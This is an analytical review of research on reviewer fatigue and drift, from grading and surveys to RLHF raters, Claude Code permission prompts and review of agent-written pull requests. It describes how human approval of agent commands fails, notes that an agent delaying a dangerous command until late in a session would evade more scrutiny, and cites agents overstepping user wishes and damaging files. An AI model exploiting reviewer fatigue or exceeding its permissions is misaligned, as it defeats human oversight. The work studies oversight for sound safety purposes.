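*30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, by Pei, Wang and Li, analyses the University of Michigan's records from Canvas, a website where students submit work and receive grades. Canvas shows graders the submissions in alphabetical order of surname by default. When graders kept to that order, students whose surnames begin with A were graded about eighth on average, and those with Z about fortieth.

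The records run from autumn 2014 to summer 2022. About 30 million of the grades came from people rather than automatic marking, but the researchers excluded very small and very large classes, pass/fail work and anything marked implausibly fast. Their main comparison by position uses about 4.4 million grades.

Early and late papers could differ for reasons unrelated to the grader, for example if weaker students hand in late. Pei and colleagues measured each mark relative to the others for the same assignment and compared papers marked by the same grader. They also adjusted for factors including the student's past and current grades, sex, ethnicity and order of submission. Their comparison group was the roughly 20% of cases in which marking order had almost no relation to surname. They used the few graders who worked from Z to A as a further test.

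The table shows how far marks fell below those for the first ten papers in a grader's queue, in standard deviations.

| Position in queue | All graders | Order unrelated to surname | Z to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 21–30 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 31–40 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 41–50 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 51–60 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

Surname order had a smaller effect. According to UMSI News' *Keeping up with the Joneses* (2024), alphabetical marking raised the grades of students with surnames from A to E by 0.3 points out of 100, compared with random order, and lowered those of students late in the alphabet by 0.3, a gap of 0.6 points. The gap reversed among the roughly 5% of graders who marked from Z to A. The penalty therefore followed position in the queue, and a difference in ability between students with early and late surnames can't explain it.

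The surname gap is small partly because most queues are short. Only 3% of papers from students with surnames U to Z were in positions 51 to 60, and a quarter were among the first ten. The gap is about 0.04 standard deviations when the penalties in the table are weighted by where each group's papers fell. If that gap corresponds to 0.6 points, the last papers in a queue of sixty lost roughly three points.

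The comparison group has a weakness, because those graders chose their own order. A grader who leaves messy or incomplete papers until the end would give lower marks there even without being tired. This might be why the penalty was larger in that group than overall. Skipping papers is a less convincing explanation for the penalty among graders who followed the alphabet in either direction.

Pei and colleagues also used language software to score the graders' comments. After allowing for the mark, comments on papers 51 to 60 were 0.14 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 standard deviations less polite than those on the first ten. Students whose papers were graded later were more likely to complain about the mark or ask for a regrade, by about three in every thousand papers.

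Pei and colleagues take the complaints as a sign that late marking was less accurate. But they defined a paper's position by the last time the grader entered a mark for it. If a student complains and the grader changes the mark, the paper is then counted as marked last, which would create some of the link between late marking and complaints. Comparing students by surname largely avoids this problem, but in that comparison the rise in complaints among students with surnames U to Z was not statistically significant.

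So graders probably became harsher, but it is less clear that they became worse. MindShift's *How the First Letter of Your Last Name Can Affect Your Grades* gives some possible explanations. Graders might get tired and irritable, or might feel they have to be strict after giving several As in a row. They might also start out too generous and become more accurate. Without an independent correct mark for each paper, we can't tell from the records whether accuracy rose or fell.

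The alphabetical default made the harshness matter more because the same students were graded late every time, though nobody intended to disadvantage them. In a shuffled queue, each student would sometimes come early and sometimes late, and most of the effect would average out over a degree. The other large grading systems in the United States and Canada also sort by surname. Canvas added a random-order option in May 2024 after the company saw a draft of the study, but MindShift reports that it kept the alphabetical default.

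### Satisficing and the pull towards agreement

The idea that tired people say yes comes largely from research on surveys. In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied Herbert Simon's concept of *satisficing* to questionnaires. Satisficing means settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. A careful respondent has to understand the question, search their memory, form a judgement and match it to one of the answers offered. Someone who satisfices a little does all of this less thoroughly, while someone who satisfices a lot skips the memory search and the judgement and picks an answer that looks reasonable.

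Krosnick expected more satisficing when questions are hard and when people are less able or less motivated to answer them. Motivation tends to fade over a long questionnaire, so satisficing should increase towards the end. One form of satisficing is acquiescence, or agreeing with a statement whatever it says, because it is easier to think of a reason it might be true than to go on to look for reasons it might not be.

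In a well-known test of acquiescence, reported in 1981, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked randomly chosen groups of Americans about the causes of crime. In one group, about 60% agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions. In another, about 57% agreed with the opposite statement. The two figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with whichever statement they heard.

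In a 2010 review, Krosnick and Presser averaged the results of many such experiments. Across ten studies, 52% of people agreed with a statement, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite. Across seven studies that looked at answers to both versions, 22% agreed with both and 10% disagreed with both. Most people are therefore not agreeing regardless of content on any given question, but the tendency to agree is large enough to reverse a close result.

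Some people agree out of politeness or deference to the interviewer rather than to save effort, and politeness and deference could be just as strong on the first question as on the last. Only acquiescence that comes from satisficing should grow with fatigue. Krosnick and Presser list fatigue among the conditions that make agreement more common, but two of the better experiments on question position measured outcomes other than agreement.

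### Late questions in long questionnaires

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009) told people that a web survey would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and separately varied the position of blocks of questions. When a block came later, people answered faster, wrote less in reply to open questions, and gave more uniform answers to sets of rating questions. Differences between the questions can't explain these results, because each block appeared early for some people and late for others.

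Answers can become more uniform without showing more agreement. Suppose a questionnaire has ten statements about a product, half favourable and half unfavourable. A person who acquiesces agrees with all ten, even those that contradict each other, while a person who repeats an answer might tick "disagree" or the middle option every time. If all ten statements are favourable, a person who acquiesces, a person who repeatedly ticks "agree" and a customer who loves the product all give the same answers.

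Similarly, a reviewer who approves sixty AI outputs in a row may be agreeing by default, repeating the last click or judging sixty good outputs correctly. Giving tired reviewers a queue in which most items deserve rejection could distinguish the first two explanations. Reviewers who agree by default would approve too many items, while those who repeat their last click would reject too many. Repetition also counteracts alternation bias.

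In some surveys, tired people lean towards no. Jeong and colleagues (2023) randomised the order of questions in household interviews that took two to three hours. Each additional hour made people between 10% and 64% more likely to skip a question, and it lowered the food spending they reported by 25%. People presumably left out purchases because reporting them takes effort and lengthens the interview.

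Kreuter and colleagues found a related pattern in 2011 with questions such as "Did you buy this?", where each yes leads to several more questions. People said yes less often when the follow-up questions came straight after each yes than when the interviewer saved them until the end. In the first arrangement, people could learn that saying yes meant more work, so the answer that tired or reluctant people prefer depends on what follows it.

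### People who label data and rate AI outputs

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether the same thing happens when people check AI suggestions. They recruited 2,784 people online to look at ten tables from company reports. Each table appeared beside a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI but chosen by the researchers, and participants had to say whether the figure was correct. Half could reject a wrong figure with a click, while the others also had to type in the right one.

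People who had to type a correction rejected fewer suggestions. They accepted more wrong figures but raised fewer false alarms, as would be expected if they had a stricter criterion for rejecting. They were no less accurate overall. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, 68% to 66%, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. The effect of requiring a correction was weak, but the requirement was randomly assigned, so the result is good evidence that effort can influence verdicts on AI outputs.

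In the same experiment, participants judged the last seven suggestions much the same way whether their first three had all been correct or all wrong, so three correct suggestions did not measurably increase trust in the supposed AI. Participants also sped up, from an average of 71 seconds on the first three tables to 48 on the rest. However, the same three tables always came first, so those tables may just have taken longer to read. Ten items are also too few to test for fatigue.

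In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), by Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9, most clearly for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign that the students were labelling with little thought.

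The evidence that the students labelled on autopilot is thin. In the finished dataset, about 15% of tweets were positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral. If labels in those proportions were shuffled, the average run would be about 1.6 tweets long, so the late runs were only slightly longer than chance. A few batches with more neutral tweets could explain the difference. The later batches also coincided with coursework deadlines, and the students spread their work over more days. When all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, their agreement was 0.98, compared with 0.65 when more than a day separated them. Speed had no clear relation to agreement.

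Another recent labelling project found little drift within a session. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether examples of a rhetorical device in research papers were annoying. The examples came in random order, with 80 hidden repeats. One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels stayed flat after the first fifth of the work. The other's jumped between two batches labelled on different days, from 5.6% to 10.0% for papers from 2026, but stayed flat within each batch. Comparing only early and late labels would have made that jump look like a gradual change.

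Neighbouring items may also affect judgements. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported that a text seemed more objective when it followed several highly subjective ones. This sounds like a contrast effect, but it is one person's impression.

The largest study of people rating AI outputs found that the raters became harsher over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed language models. Visitors can pick a winner, call it a tie or say that both answers are bad. The study used only models that stayed the same throughout, so any change in the votes on a given pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website.

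Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. For fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, and changes in prompt difficulty did not explain the rise. Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change. People could still tell which answer was better, but they expected more before calling either good enough.

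This drift took months, so it isn't evidence of fatigue within a sitting. Voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair, which counts against a short-lived contrast effect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu suggest that people's standards rose as better models became familiar. Effort is an unlikely cause, because each of the four voting options takes one click.

### How a rater's drift could reach a trained model

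Developers often use human ratings to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher predicted scores.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, work out what happens if some raters are in a state that changes their preferences. Their concern is with stress, but the arithmetic applies equally to tiredness. Let p₀ be the chance that a rater in a normal state prefers answer A to answer B, f the fraction of ratings that come from people in the altered state, and δ the amount by which that state raises the chance. The overall share that prefers A is then

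p = p₀ + f × δ

Suppose A and B are equally good, so that p₀ is 50%. Twenty per cent of ratings come from tired people, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose A because it sounds confident and they don't check it. A's overall share is then 53%. Collecting more ratings of the same kind won't bring it back to 50%, because the errors all favour A.

A reward model that fits these ratings exactly gives A an advantage of ln(0.53 ÷ 0.47), or about 0.12. Training can enlarge this advantage. In the standard theory, it multiplies the odds that the model produces A rather than B by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If λ is 0.1, a 3-point lean among the raters would multiply the odds of the confident answer by about 3.3. Real training never reaches this optimum exactly, and the values of f and δ are illustrative, not measured.

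Shuffling protects against some of these errors. If tired raters tend to pick the answer on the left, and software puts each answer on a random side, their habit adds noise and makes real differences look smaller. Shuffling the queue stops one model's answers from always coming last, as the Zimmermans' papers did. But shuffling can't remove a preference for confident or agreeable answers that grows as people tire, because that preference depends on what the answers contain.

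Because standards on Chatbot Arena rose, a developer who combined "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from 2023 and 2024 would make newer models look worse than they were. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that they could remove most of a model's drift by measuring the drift on other unchanged models, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) provides direct evidence that the way people collect labels can affect the resulting model. Annotators labelled the same tweets for hate speech and offensive language under five arrangements of the questions, and models trained on the different sets of labels behaved differently. In one arrangement, annotators labelled all their tweets for hate speech, then went through them again for offensive language. However, the experiment varied the layout of the task, not how tired the annotators were.

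A direct test of fatigue would compare models trained on ratings from early in raters' sessions with models trained on later ones. The necessary records are hard to get because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, the datasets available to researchers usually leave out time on task, breaks and workload. Their paper presents no data from real raters.

### The answer that costs least effort

If fatigue makes people try to save effort, it should push them towards whichever answer is easiest to give in their particular job. For an agree/disagree question, that usually means agreeing. In a long block of rating questions, it means repeating the previous answer. In a household interview, it means leaving out a purchase to avoid the questions about it. When people check AI figures and have to type a correction, it means accepting the figure.

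The household interviews are the best evidence that fatigue has this effect, because the researchers randomised the order and people moved towards the answer that took less effort as time passed. Beck and colleagues showed that effort matters when people check AI suggestions, but not that it matters more once they are tired. None of these experiments on AI suggestions varied both the effort needed to reject a suggestion and the length of the session.

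Exam papers graded later received lower marks, which doesn't fit neatly with the idea that tired judges choose whatever takes least effort. The quickest way to mark a paper is to skim it and give full marks, since finding and explaining a mistake takes work, so that idea predicts higher marks for later papers. Finding merit in a muddled answer is also hard work, however, so a tired grader might give less partial credit. That is plausible, especially for essays, but if the idea can explain either higher or lower marks, the lower marks give it little support.

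When people review AI outputs, the easiest verdict to enter depends on the software. Fatigue should favour approval if rejections need a written reason, but rejection if the reviewer has to sign a statement for every approval and can send work back with one click.

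## Permission prompts in an AI coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, makes it easier to approve an action than to refuse it. The agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In Manual mode, it asks the user for permission before most actions that could change something. A typical prompt in Anthropic's documentation includes a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The user can approve the command, approve it and turn off prompts for similar commands, approve it and switch to an automatic mode, or refuse it. If the user refuses without adding a comment, the agent stops work.

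Commands that only read or list files usually run without a prompt, and choosing "don't ask again" can save a rule that covers later sessions in the same project. Users still see many prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, mentions hundreds of prompts in a session. In an ordinary morning, a user could be asked to approve sixty commands, one of them dangerous.

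### Earlier research on ignored warnings

People were clicking through security warnings long before coding agents existed. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a 2007 study in which Schechter and colleagues showed people increasingly alarming warnings during an online banking task, and most carried on anyway. Studies like this couldn't show that repetition was the cause, because people might also ignore a warning the first time they see it.

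Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested repetition more directly in 2013. They showed people the same dialog box repeatedly in quick succession and then changed its text. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up a year later, showing the box more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

Outside the laboratory, people took many browser warnings seriously. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. But a browser shows these warnings only when it has found something suspicious, and most people rarely see them, whereas Claude Code asks for permission even for routine actions such as running the test suite.

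Vance and colleagues studied whether changing a warning's appearance keeps people's attention. In their first experiment, they tracked people's eyes and scanned their brains while showing them warnings over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. It fell much less for warnings that kept changing, for example by turning red, gaining a symbol, jiggling or zooming in.

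In the second experiment, people installed apps on their phones over three weeks and saw warnings about what each app requested access to. People who saw the standard warnings heeded them much less often as the weeks went by, and the decline was slower among those who saw changing warnings. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) puts the overall benefit of the changing warnings at 20%. A permission prompt that jiggles can get someone to look at a command, but it won't help them understand it.

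### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic ran a similar test on permission prompts and reported it in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. They changed only the text, so approving the prompt did no harm.

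Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, an automated check in which a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, then blocks actions that look harmful. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and its catch rate did not change with session length. The announcement also includes how often the check and the testers disagreed, which is enough to work out the full breakdown.

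| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the check failed. If they had reviewed every command the check allowed and refused the same share, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6% instead of 89.0%. Perhaps some of the 116 commands the check allowed didn't look very dangerous to anyone.

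A high catch rate is only useful if the check doesn't also block harmless commands. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, but an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. These misses, about nine in all, are too few to tell whether the check does worse on real cases than on the planted commands. In the same article, Anthropic wrote that the check should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

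### Problems with the test

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a destructive command couldn't damage anything they cared about. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of 107 software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers might have recognized that the command was dangerous and approved it anyway because nothing was at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The catch rate for people protecting their own work is probably higher than 13.6%, but this test doesn't show by how much.

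It also isn't clear how much the testers knew about programming. They are "professional testers" in the announcement's text but "paid developers" in its chart caption, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Someone who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a dangerous command, however carefully they read it.

Anthropic published the study to announce that it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the human reviewers doing badly. A gap of 75 percentage points is far too large to be chance, but its size depends on which commands the researchers chose, which the announcement doesn't list. The announcement also omits how many testers saw the dangerous command at each stage and how often they refused harmless ones. Without that false-alarm rate, readers can't calculate d′ or the criterion,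 so the fall from 17% to 5% could mean that testers got worse at recognising danger, demanded more evidence before refusing, or stopped reading.

The decline in catch rate over a session is less certain than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. That comparison would be fair if the researchers had chosen the command's position at random, but the announcement says only that they made the swap partway through the session. A tester could see the command after 50 prompts only if the session produced that many, and people who approve everything quickly may get through more prompts. Some of the decline might therefore be due to a larger share of quick approvers among the testers who saw the command late, rather than to a change in anyone's attention. The late commands probably weren't harder to spot, since the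 automated check caught them as often as the early ones.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026, which avoids the experiment's artificial setting. It used sessions that its safety system had already flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A language model graded the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The safety system may also have flagged a different mix of sessions in each mode.

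### Most testers missed the command from the start

Even if the decline is entirely real, it accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. If testers had refused dangerous commands at the early rate of 17% throughout, they would have caught about 179 instead of 143. Among testers who saw the dangerous command after 50 or more prompts, 95% approved it, and 83% would have approved it even at the early rate.

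This calculation may understate the effect of repetition. Testers who were "early in a session" had probably answered some prompts already, and any who used coding agents at work might have arrived with a habit of approving. An agent that could delay a dangerous command until late in the session would face less than a third of the early catch rate.

The decline could reflect tiredness, habituation or growing trust, and testing people again after a break would help to distinguish these explanations. Anthropic reports no such test, and there is little independent evidence that people review these prompts less carefully as the prompts accumulate. About a third of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they had become less careful over time, but this was self-reported and did not refer to a single session. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026)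 lists a decline within a session as a hypothesis for future research.

The low-prevalence effect probably contributed to the misses at every stage, since each session contained only one planted command, but it is unlikely to explain all of them. Wolfe's volunteers missed about 30% of the rare tools in baggage images, while Anthropic's testers missed 86% of the dangerous commands. The volunteers knew they were looking for tools, whereas the testers thought they were doing a coding task, which the prompts interrupted.

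People do much better when supervising the agent is their main job. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions and refused only about 6% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

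Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, unwanted actions were common, and the session was short, so the higher catch rate can't be attributed to any one difference. Many of the unwanted actions were also fairly harmless, which should have made people less inclined to block them. Another 44 people saw only ten prompts because a model had approved the other eight actions. They blocked 54% of the unwanted actions, so showing fewer prompts didn't raise the catch rate in a session this short.

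### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and suggests that many click without reading. The earlier article reported 93%. Neither article explains how the company counted approvals, so the difference isn't good evidence of a trend.

A careful reviewer would have a high approval rate if nearly all the commands were safe. If one command in 500 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of all commands, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. Those users may also refuse a command for reasons unrelated to danger, for example because they have thought of a better way to do the job. The 97% figure is therefore compatible with any catch rate from zero to 100%, and measuring the catch rate requires an experiment like the one with planted commands.

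By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Skipping them can be reasonable in an isolated environment, where the agent can do little damage, but these choices show that many users don't think the prompts are worth answering. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval contributed to the damage in 80 of the 290 reports.

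Users report being more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues that allowed multiple answers, 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default. Most (77%) said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If Anthropic's testers had similar habits, far more than 13.6% of them should have refused a clearly dangerous command. Either people overestimate how carefully they read, or the artificial setting made the testers much less careful than usual.

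### Approving a command and approving a plan

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A general tendency to agree with the software can't explain such a large difference.

Users may reject plans more often because plans contain more to object to, so the thirteenfold difference in rejection rates doesn't show that people are thirteen times as alert when they read plans. A user can reject a plan because it is too complicated, leaves out a feature or isn't what they had in mind, and sending it back for changes is a normal part of the work. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive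 command. Nobody has published how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans users approved, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't show how often users catch dangerous plans.

Still, the two decisions require different knowledge. Users can judge a plan by comparing it with what they want, which they know better than anyone. But to judge a command, they have to work out what it will do to the computer, and the prompt may not help much. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for permission, finds that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a plan or a preview of file changes. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports of file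 damage.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the information in a prompt matters. They gave each of four versions of an approval screen to 20 people, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe and the sessions were short, so neither rarity nor session length can explain why people missed unsafe requests. In many cases the danger lay in an earlier step. For instance, an agent might ask to send a file to an approved recipient after filling it with data that the user had said to keep private.

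People caught 45% of the unsafe requests when a conventional prompt gave only a short description of the action. They caught 57% when the prompt added the exact details of the action, which is closer to what Claude Code shows. They caught 76% when it also showed the user's original instructions, the relevant history and the combined effect of the action. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers randomly assigned people to the four versions of the prompt, so differences between the groups may explain part of the result.

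False alarms rose too, from 8% with the conventional prompt to 14% with the fullest one. By the formulas in the first section, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, while c fell from about 0.75 to 0.2. People were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, and they were also more willing to refuse. Their median time per decision rose from 16 to 33 seconds, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of prompts a day.

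More information wouldn't necessarily have helped Anthropic's testers, whose command was meant to be clearly dangerous on its own. It would help most with commands that look harmless, and only if people read it. People who are careful in one kind of review may not be careful in another. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote also said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers.

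## Human review of code written by AI agents

Approving a finished piece of code takes longer than approving a single command. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, a person or an agent proposes a change by opening a *pull request*. The pull request lists every line the change would add or remove, usually with a written description and the results of automated tests. A reviewer can attach *inline comments* to particular lines and then approve the change, request changes, or submit the comments without a verdict. If the project accepts the change, someone *merges* it into the main code.

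The reviewer has to work out what the change is for, whether its logic holds in unusual cases and how it fits with the rest of the program. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 software practitioners. Respondents said that when they review AI-written pull requests, they spend most of their time reasoning about difficult logic, checking tests and reading the surrounding code. About 65% said they start with less trust in an AI-written pull request than in a human-written one. If they couldn't verify part of a change in time, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one.

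Sequence effects can also arise within a single long pull request, because the reviewer goes through its files one after another, usually in alphabetical order. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an experiment in which 106 people reviewed code with a planted defect in each of two files. The odds of finding one type of defect were 64% lower when its file came last than when it came first. Position made no difference for the other type.

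### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

The main evidence on how reviewers change with experience comes from *AIDev* (2026), a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and Cognition's Devin. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used the part that covers popular projects, over about seven months to July 2025. They analysed 11,429 reviews by the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests. They sorted each person's reviews by date, divided them into tenths and pooled the results.

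| Measure | First tenth of each reviewer's experience | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Reviews that did neither | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by 14.5 percentage points and inline comments fell by 22%. These figures overstate how much the typical reviewer changed, because the table compares the two extremes and gives busy reviewers more weight. The median reviewer did 17 reviews, but 52 people did 50 or more each. When Yu and colleagues compared the first and second halves of each person's reviews and gave each reviewer equal weight, the approval rate rose from 30.5% to 36.6%. About 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% didn't change.

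This drift took weeks or months, so it can't be tiredness that builds up over a sitting and goes away with a night's sleep. It also went in the opposite direction from the drift on Chatbot Arena, where people who rated AI answers became harsher over time.

The median time between the opening of a pull request and a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of a person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues suggest that pull requests were waiting longer in reviewers' backlogs while reviewers spent less time reading them. The longer wait in backlogs is plausible, but they had no measure of reading time. The 3.9 and 13.5 hours include nights, weekends and everything else the reviewer was doing, so reading time could have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

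### Human-written code, calendar time and size

General leniency or exhaustion among reviewers is unlikely to explain the rise in the approval rate for agents' code, because the rate for human-written code fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human-written code. By June, the rate for human-written code was 29.1%, and the rate for agents' code was about ten points higher.

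The comparison has weaknesses. It compares groups of reviewers rather than how the same person treated both kinds of code, because too few people had reviewed enough of each. The mix of agents also changed. In the data used in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Codex and Copilot appear only from mid-May 2025, so the January and June figures describe largely different agents.

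Companies updated their agents during these months, so approvals might have risen because the code was getting better. To check this, Yu and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each of 343 reviewers, using the date and the number of previous reviews to predict approval. Approval became more likely with experience for 65% of reviewers, but with later dates for only 46%. The researchers conclude that experience drives the trend. But each reviewer's experience increases over time, so the two predictors rise together, and a model fitted to a couple of dozen reviews can barely separate their effects.

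Agents' pull requests didn't get smaller over the period either, which counts against the idea that reviewers were approving more because they had less to read. Better code could still explain the increase in approvals, since two changes of the same length can differ greatly in quality.

### What an approval rate counts

Some of the rise in the approval rate could come from fewer rounds of comments, without any loss of care. A single pull request can receive several reviews, and more than half of the reviews in the study neither approved nor requested changes. If a reviewer comments on a change three times and then approves it, one review in four is an approval, a rate of 25%. If the reviewer comments only twice before approving the next change, the rate is 33%. The longer waits are some evidence against this explanation, because later rounds come longer after a pull request is opened, so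 dropping them should shorten the median wait.

Data on merging also suggest that not many more changes got through as approvals rose. Pinna and colleagues found that the share of pull requests merged rose steadily only for Devin and stayed flat for Copilot. Yet the approval rate rose most among Copilot's reviewers, by 9.1 points. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) divided each project's period of agent use into quarters. The estimated probability that a project would merge an agent's pull request was 65.4% in the first quarter and 67.7% in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These studies followed agents and projects instead of individual reviewers, so they don't directly contradict Yu and colleagues.

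According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects on average merge about a third of agents' pull requests without human review, only slightly more than for human-written ones. If reviewers learn over time which changes are safe to merge without a formal review, the changes they still review will be harder than before. That would lower the measured approval rate and hide some of the growth in trust.

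A recorded approval doesn't show that anyone read the code. *Who Approved This?* (2026) quotes an engineer at a financial technology startup who said "I answer agent work with agent review". A second agent reviewed the code, and the engineer then checked its findings. Someone who works this way can miss whatever the second agent missed, but the recorded approval looks the same as any other.

### Habituation or earned trust

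Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents deserved more trust, a growing backlog pushed them towards approval, or they had become habituated and were approving by reflex. They favour habituation under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect the code just as closely, whereas these reviewers wrote fewer comments. Comments also fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most, with a correlation of −0.56.

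That argument relies too heavily on comments. A reviewer who reads every line of better code will find less to comment on. Reviewers also tend to raise fewer objections when they approve code than when they request changes, so comments should fall as approvals rise, whatever the cause. And a reviewer with good reason to trust a source can sensibly check it less, so even a real drop in inspection wouldn't rule out earned trust.

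More comments don't reliably mean that reviewers are finding more faults. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) found that files near the top of a pull request attract more comments, yet developers later had to fix bugs in more than 57% of those files. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that over a quarter of the human comments it examined on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed test. The study covered general discussion rather than inline comments, but inline comments could include such instructions too.

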